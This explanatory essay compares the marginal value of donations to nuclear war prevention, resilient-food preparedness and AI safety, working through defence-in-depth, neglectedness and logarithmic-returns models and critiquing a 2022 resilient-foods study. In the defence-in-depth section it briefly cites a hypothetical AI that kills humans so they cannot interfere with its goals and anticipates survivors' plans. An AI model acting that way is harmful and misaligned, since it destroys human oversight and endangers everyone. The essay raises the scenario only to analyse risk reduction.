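# Comparing the next dollar for nuclear risk, catastrophe preparedness and AI safety

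## What is being compared, and in what units?

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Researchers who study them usually count nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence among the possible causes. A small group of foundations, charities and private donors pays for work to make these catastrophes less likely, and these funders have to decide in which field their next donation would achieve the most.

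Suppose a donor has $10 million and three options. The first is work to prevent a nuclear war. The second is preparation to feed people after one, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, an effect researchers call nuclear winter. The third is AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI.

Governments do most of the work of preventing nuclear war, through inspections, non-proliferation treaties, security at nuclear sites and diplomacy. Private money mostly funds research and advocacy, for instance on how to stop a false alarm from setting off a launch. Governments spend billions on the field, so ten million dollars is a small addition.

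Preparation for a food catastrophe centres on resilient foods, which people can produce at scale with little sunlight: seaweed, sugar from plant fibre, and protein from gas-fed bacteria. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) cites costs of $1–20 million for a pilot plant that tests a new chemical process, averaging about $10 million, so the donor could build one. The money could instead cover a good deal of planning, such as working out how factories that turn natural gas into fish feed could switch to human food in an emergency. Companies are building those factories anyway, so the plan would cost little relative to what it might achieve.

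In AI safety, money mostly buys people's time. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that funding one researcher for a whole career costs $3–10 million, with a mean of $6 million, so a donor with $10 million could pay for one or two. Seed grants are much smaller. EA Funds, a grantmaker that launched a Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, expects its grants to typically be below $150,000 and thinks that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs. Its earlier Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants with just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. At that average, $10 million would pay for roughly 230 grants.

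The donor cannot look up which option is best. Giving What We Can assesses grantmakers on donors' behalf, but the two funds it relied on for catastrophic risk are both closing. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the organisation's researchers approached eight possible replacements and found one ready for assessment, a nuclear weapons policy fund at Longview Philanthropy, with results due in December. They have not yet evaluated the Transformative AI Fund either.

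Researchers began comparing nuclear and food interventions with AI safety because the existential-risk community usually ranked AI safety first, with asteroids, climate change and pandemics generally lower. Denkenberger and colleagues reasoned that if resilient foods did more good per dollar than AI safety, they might be the top priority. This replaces many comparisons with one, but it assumes the community's ranking is right. If AI safety did not deserve first place, doing more good per dollar than AI safety is weaker evidence that an intervention does. An intervention that does less good per dollar than AI safety could still be worth funding. The same researchers point out that existential-risk funders also pay for work on engineered pandemics without requiring it to outperform AI safety.

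### Three places to stop a catastrophe

Preventing a nuclear war and feeding people afterwards address the same danger at different stages. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages and names a layer of defence for each. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes one that has started less likely to grow to a global scale. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction, for example because enough people survive with enough food to rebuild.

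A danger has to get past all three layers, so its probability of causing extinction is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that a catastrophe happens, g the probability that it then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe then causes extinction. With invented numbers of 10%, 50% and 2%, p is 0.1%. Cutting e from 2% to 1% halves p. So does cutting c from 10% to 5%, although that is a cut of five percentage points instead of one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask how many times a budget could halve each term, and to ignore the change in percentage points. A term close to 100% is usually a bad target. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so money is better spent on deflecting the asteroid or securing food.

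Work to prevent nuclear war lowers c. Denkenberger and colleagues place resilient foods mainly in the resilience layer, where they lower e, though food that kept billions of people alive would presumably lower g as well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the boundaries between layers are not crisp. AI safety is mostly prevention. *Defence in Depth* gives the example of an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. Such a system could anticipate survivors' plans and act against them. If so, g and e are both high and hard to halve, which leaves lowering c as the main way to reduce the risk.

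Because the cheapest opportunities in any layer run out, a large enough budget should fund every layer. Denkenberger and colleagues read the framework as implying that funders should usually support the three layers equally, and since nuclear money goes mostly to prevention, they treat this imbalance as a point in favour of resilient foods. The original argument supports only a significant share for every layer when the total budget is large, not necessarily an equal one, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly do not address how to divide money between different risks. The framework can help the donor choose between preventing a war and surviving it, but to compare AI safety with either, the donor needs an estimate of what a dollar achieves.

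### The average dollar and the next dollar

The average return on a sum of money is its total benefit divided by the sum. The marginal return is the benefit of the next dollar, given what other people have spent or will spend anyway, and it can differ greatly from the average.

In a hypothetical field, the first $1 million prevented 50 units of harm, the second 25, the third 10 and the fourth 5, because funders chose the best projects first. The four million prevented 90 units in total, an average of 22.5 per million, but a fifth million would prevent only 2. In a second field that nobody has funded, the first million would prevent 8 units. That is less than each of the first three million prevented in the older field, but a donor giving the next million would still prevent four times as much harm in the new field as in the older one.

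Comparisons between these fields depend heavily on how quickly returns fall, and most assume logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of cumulative spending brings the same benefit. When the gift is $10 million, "the next dollar" can also be misleading, because the last dollar may do less good than the first. Nuclear prevention and AI safety are large enough that the first and last dollars should do about equally well. But by the 2022 count, less than $1 million had gone directly into preparing resilient foods for a catastrophe. A $10 million gift would have multiplied that total more than tenfold, and its last dollar would have bought much less than its first. For a field that small, the donor should estimate the average return over the whole gift. Some purchases, such as a pilot plant, are also worth very little unless they are funded in full.

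The value of the next dollar also depends on what others will spend anyway. EA Funds expects a great deal of philanthropic money to reach AI work soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to absorb it. If that is right, a dollar that helps found an organisation now could have a much higher marginal return than one that arrives later with the rest of the money, although both count as AI safety spending.

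### Why it is easier to rank problems than solutions

Estimating a marginal return directly is hard, so many donors begin with a rougher method, the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours later published a version with explicit units:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
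- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle units and leaves good done per extra dollar. For example, a hypothetical problem carries a 1% risk of existential catastrophe and already has $1 billion in funding. If doubling that funding would solve a tenth of the problem, then adding $10 million, a 1% increase, would solve about a thousandth of it and cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the problem had only $100 million in funding, the same $10 million would be a 10% increase and would achieve ten times as much.

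The calculation depends on how the analyst defines the problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* concedes that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes the common mistake of combining the importance of a broad problem with the spending on a narrow one. Dividing the whole harm of nuclear war by the money spent on resilient foods would be an example. The importance figure has to exclude deaths from the blasts and firestorms, because food can't prevent them.

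Comparison is even harder for single interventions, because one problem can have many solutions, which may be more or less neglected than the problem itself. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* uses climate change as an example: the problem attracts plenty of attention, but only a few organisations work on preserving rainforest. Resilient foods are likewise more neglected than nuclear war. But a lack of funding does not prove that an intervention is promising. The idea may be useless, or it may address a part of a crowded problem defined so narrowly that nobody has funded it. Denkenberger and colleagues conclude that the framework "cannot be directly applied to interventions" and use it only as a rough check on their model.

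Some sources draw the line less firmly. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* recommends the same steps for comparing projects within an area, and *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* argues that the later stage of ranking problems differs only slightly from evaluating interventions. The second point seems right about the arithmetic, because both exercises aim to estimate good done per dollar. But 80,000 Hours' example, research into malaria against research into HIV, compares two smaller problems, each with its own death toll and budget. A pilot plant for bacterial protein has neither, so the donor has to ask what it costs, how likely it is to work and how much loss it would prevent.

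### Three units for the answer

The first unit is the share of humanity's long-term value that a dollar preserves. Denkenberger and colleagues use it because nobody can confidently say how much the long-term future is worth, but they can still express a loss as a percentage of it. Their estimate for AI safety ranges from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per dollar at the 5th percentile to 1 × 10⁻¹¹ at the 95th.

Numbers that small are awkward to think with, so some funders prefer basis points of existential risk removed per billion dollars. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001. To convert, multiply by a billion dollars and then by the 10,000 basis points in a whole:

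share per dollar × 10⁹ × 10⁴ = share per dollar × 10¹³

The range for AI safety becomes 0.2 to 100 basis points per billion dollars. This is a rate, like miles per hour, and does not predict what spending a full billion would achieve. The 2022 study's most favourable figure for resilient foods, 2 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar, converts to 20,000 basis points per billion, which would be twice the total value that could be saved. But the original figure is an average over roughly $100 million, and at that rate $100 million would save 20% of long-term value, which is startling but possible.

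The conversion also changes what is being measured, because a share of long-term value includes partial losses. If a war were certain to leave the future a tenth worse, perhaps because the survivors built harsher societies, that would count as a loss of 1,000 basis points of value. It would not count as existential risk at all, since most of humanity's potential would remain. The two units match exactly only when every loss in the model comes from a catastrophe that destroys all long-term value.

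Both units carry strong value judgements. They give people in the distant future about as much weight as people alive today, which makes preserving the future far more important than nearly everything else. The first unit also counts the certain loss of a tenth of the future as equal to a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it. A donor who especially dreads extinction could reasonably reject that.

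The third unit, the cost per expected present life saved, leaves out future generations. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand people counts as one life. If an AI catastrophe would kill 9 billion people, removing one basis point of that risk saves 900,000 expected lives. If removing that basis point costs $1 billion, each expected life saved costs about $1,100.

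Denkenberger and colleagues report $16 to $12,000 per life for AI safety on this basis. (Dividing through from their rounded range above gives about $11 to $5,600, a difference of up to about a factor of two, which is small compared with the width of either range.) For global health programmes they cite $900 to $7,000, from the charity evaluator GiveWell. For resilient foods they cite $0.20 to $400, from an earlier study that covered only the loss of about a tenth of world food production and excluded nuclear winter.

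That last range shows how much the choice of unit can matter. One estimate puts the deaths from a 10% food shortfall at 500 million. A donor who counts present lives will see preparing for it as an extraordinary bargain, but one who counts only long-term value must first ask whether the shortfall would do lasting damage to civilisation or the survivors would recover within a few decades.

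## How does past spending predict the return on the next dollar?

Under logarithmic returns, the only thing a donor needs to know about a field's past is how much money it has received. Call this cumulative spending x and write the total benefit as

B = k ln(x)

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that differs between fields. Doubling the spending adds k ln(2x) − k ln(x), which is always k ln 2. The slope of the curve is the marginal return:

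marginal return = k/x

Few people have any feel for k, but a specialist can at least guess what a doubling of spending would achieve. Suppose a field works on a risk R and each doubling removes a share d of it. The benefit of a doubling is then Rd. It is also k ln 2, so

k = Rd / ln 2

marginal return = Rd / (x ln 2)

R stays fixed at its starting value, so each doubling of spending removes the same number of percentage points of risk. If d is 2%, the risk would reach zero after 50 doublings, but this isn't a problem in practice because 50 doublings would multiply spending by about a million billion.

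If a gift moves a field from a dollars to b dollars, then

average return = k ln(b/a) / (b − a)

If r is b/a, the first dollar does (r − 1)/ln r times as much as the average dollar, and the last does (r − 1)/(r ln r) times as much. When a gift doubles a field's funding, these ratios are 1.44 and 0.72, so the average is a decent estimate for every dollar of the gift. When a gift multiplies the funding by 100, the first dollar does about 21 times as much as the average and the last about a fifth as much. Denkenberger and colleagues rely on this kind of conversion for resilient foods, where the planned spending is about 100 times what the field had received.

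### An invented comparison

This example uses invented numbers. Both fields have the same d but differ in the size of the risk and the money they have received.

| | Large field | Small field |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (R) | 10% | 0.5% |
| Share of the risk removed per doubling (d) | 2% | 2% |
| Cumulative spending (x) | $5 billion | $20 million |
| Effect of the next doubling | 20 basis points | 1 basis point |
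| Marginal return, in basis points per billion dollars | 5.8 | 72 |

The next dollar does 12.5 times as much good in the small field. The field's risk is 1/20 as large, but it has received 1/250 as much money, and 250 divided by 20 is 12.5.

That lead shrinks as money arrives. A $10 million gift would remove about 0.58 basis points in the small field and 0.06 in the large one, a ratio of ten. With d equal, the fields tie when their spending is in the same ratio as their risks, 20 to 1, which happens once the small field has received $250 million. If d differs, the tie comes where

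x₁/x₂ = R₁d₁ / (R₂d₂)

So the small field would also lose its lead at today's spending if a doubling removed 25% of the large risk instead of 2%. Anyone who accepts the figure of 12.5 must believe the two values of d are reasonably close.

A funder does the most good with a budget by moving dollars to the field where the next dollar does more good, until marginal returns are equal. Under logarithmic returns, each field's total is then proportional to its Rd. In the example, the large field should end up with $20 for every $1 in the small one. Because the large field's $5 billion is already spent, the next $230 million should all go to the small field. After that, new money should follow the 20-to-1 split.

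*Concave and convex altruism*, a 2022 essay on the shape of returns, applies this rule by recommending that donors fund whatever has the best marginal return until something else overtakes it. The essay adds that donors with the same goals can do this without agreeing on a plan, as long as returns diminish everywhere. They still need to know what the others have already given, or several may fill the same gap.

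### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a co-author of *Defence in Depth*, made much of the case in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014 and 2015. He starts with one-off problems whose difficulty nobody knows to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture. In his simplified model, spending achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved.

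A person who can't say how many zeros the threshold has should give each plausible factor of ten about the same probability. If the threshold lies somewhere between L and H dollars, then

chance of success by the time spending reaches x = ln(x/L) / ln(H/L)

Suppose a problem is solved only when total spending reaches an unknown threshold, which for illustration lies between $1 million and $10 billion. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $100 million to $1 billion therefore adds as much as going from $10 million to $100 million, but costs ten times as much. If x is total spending so far and the range runs from L to H, the next dollar raises the chance of success by about 1/(x ln(H/L)). The marginal return is therefore proportional to 1/x, even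 though the problem is all-or-nothing.

If the field has spent $100 million without solving the problem, the donor can rule out the cheaper half of the range, which doubles the original estimate of the next dollar's chance of success to 1/(x ln(H/x)). From there, returns fall more slowly than under the simple logarithmic rule. If the problem is still unsolved at $1 billion, the next dollar has a fifth of the chance it had at $100 million, rather than a tenth. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. This distribution has no upper limit and keeps the chance exactly proportional to 1/x.

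He admits that spreading probability evenly is crude, but estimates that the error is at most about a factor of two over the middle of the range. A reader commenting on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the first post in the series, reasonably asked whether any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution, and whether outright success or failure is a realistic picture of technical progress. The model also leaves out work whose cost people can predict, such as giving every child a laptop.

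This means d should not vary wildly between such problems, because it depends on the width of the difficulty range only through a logarithm. A problem whose difficulty might span six orders of magnitude has half the marginal return, at the same spending, of one that spans three. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) estimates rough limits on d in a different way. It assumes that a 10% chance of success per doubling is typical. A problem ten times harder would need 1,000 times the resources for the same 10% chance, which is unusually bad for anything solvable. A problem ten times easier would need only one doubling to solve, and few important problems that easy are still open. So d should lie between about 1% and 100%, except where a solution is impossible or nobody has a plan of attack. That range is too wide to settle the invented comparison, since two values of d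 within it could easily differ by a factor of 12.5.

Cotton-Barratt has a second argument for fields that contain many problems, some of them already solved, as existential-risk fields do. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. Solving the cheapest ten costs $10 million, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each batch brings the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

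The result does not require funders to choose projects perfectly. Cotton-Barratt gets roughly the same curve whether people choose projects by benefit per dollar or start with the easiest. The curve changes only modestly if they work on everything at once. In his simulation of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, raising total spending from 200 units to 1,000 cut the marginal return to about a quarter instead of the expected fifth. The gap was wider near the end of the list, where doubling spending from 1,000 to 2,000 cut the return by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

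The argument holds only if the problems' difficulties spread over several factors of ten and easy problems are about as valuable as hard ones. If the easy ones are also the most valuable, returns fall faster. If one discovery is worth more than all the rest together, the curve has a jump and no smooth rule will fit it.

Some data fit the logarithmic pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that science produced first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while its resources grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt points to the same pattern in new drug approvals in the United States, though he grants that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of leading contributors to a field grew with the logarithm of its total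 number of contributors in mature fields, and closer to the square root in young ones. All of this evidence comes from fields whose output can be counted. Nobody can count the existential catastrophes that a grant prevented, so we can apply logarithmic returns to nuclear risk, catastrophe preparedness and AI safety only by analogy.

### What a different curve would change

Wagner-Döbler's square root matters because resilient foods are a young field and the return on each extra dollar falls more slowly on a square-root curve than on a logarithmic one. The table below recalculates the invented comparison for four curves, assuming that the fields differ only in the size of the risk and the money received.

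| Marginal return proportional to | Small field's return ÷ large field's | Spending ratio at which they tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (returns never fall) | 0.05 | none |
| 1/√x (square-root benefit) | 0.8 | 400 to 1 |
| 1/x (logarithmic benefit) | 12.5 | 20 to 1 |
| 1/x^1.5 (faster decline) | about 200 | about 7 to 1 |

With square-root returns, the large field comes out slightly ahead. So the choice of curve alone can determine which field ranks higher, at least when the analyst assumes the same curve for every field and calculates each field's return from its spending.

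The danger is much smaller if the analyst estimates d separately for each field at its present size. The marginal return is then Rd/x times a constant, 1.44 for a logarithmic curve and 1.21 for a square-root curve, and the constant cancels when both fields follow the same curve. The error in the table comes from assuming that d is equal for both fields. Under square-root returns, doubling a $5 billion field achieves about 16 times as much, relative to the risk, as doubling a $20 million field. A donor who suspects this should ask specialists in each field what doubling that field would do, rather than use one field's answer for both.

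Returns can also fall faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* discusses a planner with several lines of inquiry that differ greatly in promise. If each costs the same and is half as promising as the one before, their total value approaches a ceiling of twice the first, however many the planner pursues. This differs from the result for Cotton-Barratt's batches of problems because in his example the price rises by factors of ten while the value of each problem stays the same. Returns can be better than logarithmic, according to the same piece, when a few options are enormously better than the rest and the planner can recognise them in advance.

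For philanthropy as a whole, a commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance* doubted, on empirical and theoretical grounds, that returns fall faster than logarithmically. In an economic model of growth and risk, Leopold Aschenbrenner found that if returns to research do diminish rapidly and economic growth adds a lot of danger, humanity may be unable to avert an eventual catastrophe.

### Very small fields and fixed costs

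The formula k/x for the marginal return cannot be right when past spending x is near zero, because it would make the first dollar in an untouched field infinitely valuable. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives a counterexample from early in the COVID pandemic, when nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, since sums that small could not pay for distributing doses to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had an appreciable chance.

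Another commenter on the same post had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and given up because there were no organisations to fund. Donors could eventually create some, but the first few million would mostly go towards setting them up.

One fix is to add a constant c to x, so that the marginal return becomes k/(x + c) and stays finite at zero. If c is $10 million, the next dollar in the small field of the invented comparison does about 8 times as much as one in the large field, instead of 12.5 times. For a field that has received only $1 million, the ratio falls from 250 to about 23. Nobody knows the right value of c, so there is good reason to distrust any very high ratio that comes from a very small x.

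Fixed costs cause a different problem. Suppose a research programme prevents 5 units of harm with its first million dollars, then 4, 3 and 2 with the next three. A pilot plant costs $4 million and prevents 24 units once it runs, but nothing before that. A donor with $4 million who considers only one million at a time will always pick the research and prevent 14 units instead of 24. For projects like the plant, *Concave and convex altruism* recommends multiplying the value of a realistic best case by the chance of reaching it, then dividing by the whole cost. A donor who can afford only a quarter of the plant also has to know whether others will pay the rest. The essay suggests conditional pledges, which are refunded if the project misses its target.

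Uncertainty softens thresholds, as it does in Cotton-Barratt's model. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) works out the chance that extra money makes the difference when other people will spend a given amount anyway. If the cost of a solution could lie anywhere across four factors of ten, raising the total from $100 million to $110 million has about a 1% chance of being decisive:

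ln(110/100) / ln(10,000) ≈ 0.01

The return on this all-or-nothing problem is smooth only because the cost of solving it is so uncertain. An engineer can usually estimate the cost of a pilot plant to within a factor of two or three, so a donor can reasonably use the logarithmic curve for a broad research programme and still treat the plant as a single purchase.

Other work has no threshold and hardly any diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last. Storing food is roughly like this, at least until the purchases push up prices. Until then, the amount a funder has already stored is little help in predicting what the next tonne will cost, so neglectedness is a poor guide to the return on the next dollar.

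### The argument that returns increase

Some people argue that later dollars spent on reducing extinction risk should do more good than earlier ones. If the chance of extinction is 0.2% every year, humanity can expect to last 500 years. Halving the rate to 0.1% adds 500 years, halving it again adds 1,000, and a third halving adds 2,000. If every halving costs the same, the return on money rises as the risk falls.

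The argument is weakest on how much it costs to halve the risk. If doubling spending removes 2% of the remaining annual risk, the expected future gets about 2% longer, and the marginal return still falls almost as fast as 1/x. Returns increase only if doubling spending more than halves the risk. The argument also depends on the work lowering the annual risk permanently. If humanity faces a danger only once, halving a 10% risk saves five percentage points, and halving it again saves only two and a half.

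A related argument is that each reduction in risk makes the next more valuable, because humanity has to survive every danger it faces and the chances of surviving each one multiply. In an example from Adam Elga, risks of 98%, 91% and 57% together leave a 0.08% chance of survival, and removing any one of them does little while the other two remain. A commenter replied that near-term extinction risks are very small, in which case the benefits of reducing them almost add up. The reply holds well enough for the risks in the invented comparison. With a 10% risk and a 0.5% risk, removing the smaller one raises the chance of survival by 0.45 percentage points instead of 0.5, a difference of a tenth, which is too small to matter beside a ratio of 12.5.

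### Early money that buys information

The first money in a field can be worth much more than its direct effect, because funders learn from it whether to spend more. A hypothetical programme costs $50 million, has a one-in-ten chance of working and would remove 5 basis points of risk if it worked. Its expected benefit is half a basis point. If the same $50 million would remove 1 basis point elsewhere, funders should turn the programme down.

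Suppose a $1 million trial could show reliably whether the programme works. There is a one-in-ten chance that the programme works, in which case funders could switch their $50 million to it and gain 4 basis points. The trial's expected value is therefore 0.4 basis points, about 20 times what $1 million buys elsewhere. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest thinking about the high return on the next resilient-food dollar this way.

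This kind of value does not follow a logarithmic curve. A second trial of the same question adds very little if the first was reliable. Even the first trial has no value if nobody has $50 million to spend acting on a good result, or if the funders would have gone ahead whatever it showed.

### Which total belongs in x?

So far x has meant the money a field has already received. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt instead uses the total the field will have received by the time the solution is needed, counting only relevant work. If other funders will bring that total to X whatever the donor does, the donor's dollar makes it X + 1, and the gain is k/X. Giving early does not change the final total.

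This can change a comparison a good deal. Suppose that by the time it matters, other people will have raised spending in the invented example to $25 billion in the large field and $400 million in the small one. The small field's lead then falls from 12.5 times to about 3 times. If the small field instead stays at $20 million while the large one grows to $25 billion, the lead rises to more than 60 times. If both totals grow by the same factor, the lead doesn't change.

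The relevant date is often unknown. A nuclear war could start next year or in 2060, and a food plan would have received far more money by 2060. The marginal return depends on 1/x, where x is the money the field has received by the time war comes, so the donor should average 1/x over the possible dates. If the war is equally likely to come when the field has received $20 million and when it has received $200 million, the right figure for x is about $36 million, not the simple average of $110 million. The figure is lower because a dollar given today does more good if war comes early, when fewer others have had time to contribute.

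The reasoning changes if early money attracts later money. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field grows in proportion to the work already done, so adding 1% to the total today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. The marginal return then depends on the total so far. He applied both models to a choice within AI safety, between preparing for advanced AI within 20 years and preparing for it 20 to 70 years away. The inputs were guesses made in 2015 by between five and eight colleagues at his institute. Their median guesses made the early scenario 0.22 times as likely as the later one, and present work 1.5 times as relevant to it. They expected the later problem to receive 10 times as much work in total. Under the first model, multiplying these gives about 3, which favours preparing for early AI. The second model leaves out the relevance factor and replaces the expected totals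 with past work, of which the later problem had received 3 times as much. The result is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.7, which favours preparing for the later scenario. These guesses are not useful evidence about AI timelines now, but the example shows that the choice of model can reverse the conclusion.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between his two models. A seed grant that founds an organisation is probably closer to the second model, since a working organisation can raise its own money. A contribution to a field that large funders have already decided to expand is closer to the first. Its return may even be below k/X if those funders give less in response, although the money they hold back can do some good elsewhere.

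In some cases annual spending matters more than any cumulative total. If the world will solve a problem sooner or later, an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with nuclear fusion, using rough figures of $5 billion in annual research spending, $1,000 billion in annual benefit and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. The expected benefit per dollar is

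0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100) ≈ 22

or $22 for each dollar spent. A food plan could work similarly. In a field that spends $100 million a year, an extra $10 million might finish the plan five weeks sooner, and its value would be the chance that a war starts in those five weeks multiplied by the harm the plan would prevent.

### Knowledge that stops being useful

Cumulative totals also count a dollar spent in 1985 as if it were still having an effect. Some of that spending may be, but factories close, specialists retire and treaties lapse. Denkenberger and colleagues use two ranges for how long research and planning on resilient foods would stay useful. One is 5 to 50 years, and the other is 30 to 150 years, based on the rate at which industry replaces its equipment.

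Suppose a field has received $10 million a year for 40 years, and its results lose 5% of their remaining usefulness each year. Cumulative spending is $400 million, but only about $170 million worth of work is still useful. The next dollar's immediate effect is therefore more than twice what you would estimate from cumulative spending. But the results it funds also fade by 5% a year, so their total benefit equals that of about 20 years at full strength.

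When spending is steady for long enough, these two effects cancel. The useful stock settles at the annual budget of $10 million divided by the 5% decay rate, or $200 million. If k now measures benefit per year, a new dollar adds k/$200 million in its first year and about 20 times that over its life, or k divided by the annual budget. Faster decay would shrink the stock and shorten the dollar's life by the same factor, leaving the answer unchanged. So for an old field that mostly maintains what it has, the annual budget is a better guide to the return on the next dollar than total past spending.

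## What did the comparison of resilient foods with AI safety find?

In 2022, Denkenberger and colleagues compared the two fields using two models, both with logarithmic returns, and found that resilient foods did more good per dollar than AI safety at every level of spending they considered. The next dollar for resilient foods did 400 times as much good as the next dollar for AI safety in the first model and 100 times as much in the second. For the last dollar of a resilient foods programme costing about $100 million, the factors were 6 and 4.

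They are 84% to 99% confident in these rankings, assuming the models are sound. They also warn that nobody can predict the far future well, so readers should be less confident than those percentages suggest. Three of the four authors have ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that researches resilient foods and would gain if funders acted on the result. Two of the four have also published on AI safety.

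### The estimate for resilient foods

The study covers two kinds of catastrophe. One is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which could block the sun for 5 to 10 years. The other is a sudden loss of about a tenth of the world's food production, perhaps from a regional nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption or bad harvests on several continents at once. For each catastrophe, the benefit of preparing is

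annual chance × share of the future lost × share of that loss prevented × years the preparation stays useful

The average return is the sum of the two benefits divided by the cost of preparing. The cost appears only once because much the same research and planning would help in both catastrophes.

The researchers entered most inputs as ranges. A computer drew a value from each range, calculated the result and repeated this 32,000 times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Most of the ranges have a long tail of high values, so the mean result is well above the median.

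Both models have this structure but use different inputs. David Denkenberger chose the inputs for the first, drawing partly on a survey of researchers, and his co-author Anders Sandberg chose those for the second. The table gives the means.

| Input (mean) | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of the future lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
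| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Annual chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of the future lost in a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 30% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of preparing | $80 million | $40 million |

In the survey model, each year of being prepared saves about 0.08% of humanity's long-term value by reducing the harm from a nuclear war, and about 0.12% by doing the same for smaller shortfalls. Over 20 years that comes to 3.9% for $80 million, or about 4,800 basis points per billion dollars. With Sandberg's inputs, being prepared saves 0.007% a year for 75 years. That comes to 0.5% for $40 million, or about 1,300 basis points per billion.

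These two results are closer than the estimates behind them. Sandberg's estimate of the lasting damage from a 10% shortfall is more than 400 times lower than the survey's, but he also expects preparation to cost half as much and last almost four times as long. If preparation lasted 20 years and cost $80 million, as in the survey model, his other inputs would give only about 180 basis points per billion dollars, 27 times less than the survey model's result. So the agreement between the models is weak evidence that either is right.

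The survey model's estimate of the chance of nuclear war comes from a 2013 analysis by Barrett and colleagues of how a false alarm could lead to nuclear war. Their range was 0.02% to 7% a year. Denkenberger used the same range in an earlier version of the model, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*. A commenter objected that a 7% annual risk implies a war about every 14 years, which is hard to reconcile with 75 years without one.

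The 2022 version starts from Barrett's range and adjusts it for the 47 years after 1975 in which no false alarm led to war. This lowers the mean risk from about 2% to about 0.8%. The assumed risk keeps falling with each further year of peace and averages 0.6% over the period. The model still leaves out deliberate attacks and any war involving China, so in that respect it probably understates the case for resilient foods.

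### Eight answers to a survey

ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophic risks. Eight replied, and four of them were ALLFED affiliates, including two of the paper's authors. The survey asked how much of humanity's potential each catastrophe would destroy, how much of that loss ALLFED's work would already prevent, and how much more another $100 million or so would prevent. In each run, the survey model picks one of the eight answers at random.

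Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the affiliates may overrate both the danger and the remedy. They also point out that the questions presuppose that a war would leave the future worse and that resilient foods would help.

Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, a project that publishes expert evaluations of research. In *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"* (2023), he suggests removing the affiliates' answers and running the model again. He adds that the paper presents the lowest of eight answers as the 5th percentile, when it is really the 13th. The figures for the cost of preparing and the years it stays useful came from 2016 estimates by Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, another of the paper's authors, rather than from the survey.

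The change from the earlier version is another reason for caution. For that version, Denkenberger asked 31 researchers and received seven replies, whose mean estimate was that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 17% of humanity's potential. By 2022 the mean was 42%. One additional reply could not have raised it that far, because that reply would have had to put the loss at 217%. Either several answers changed or the method of averaging did. According to the 2022 paper, its analysis used the raw answers instead of fitting smooth curves to them, which may explain part of the jump.

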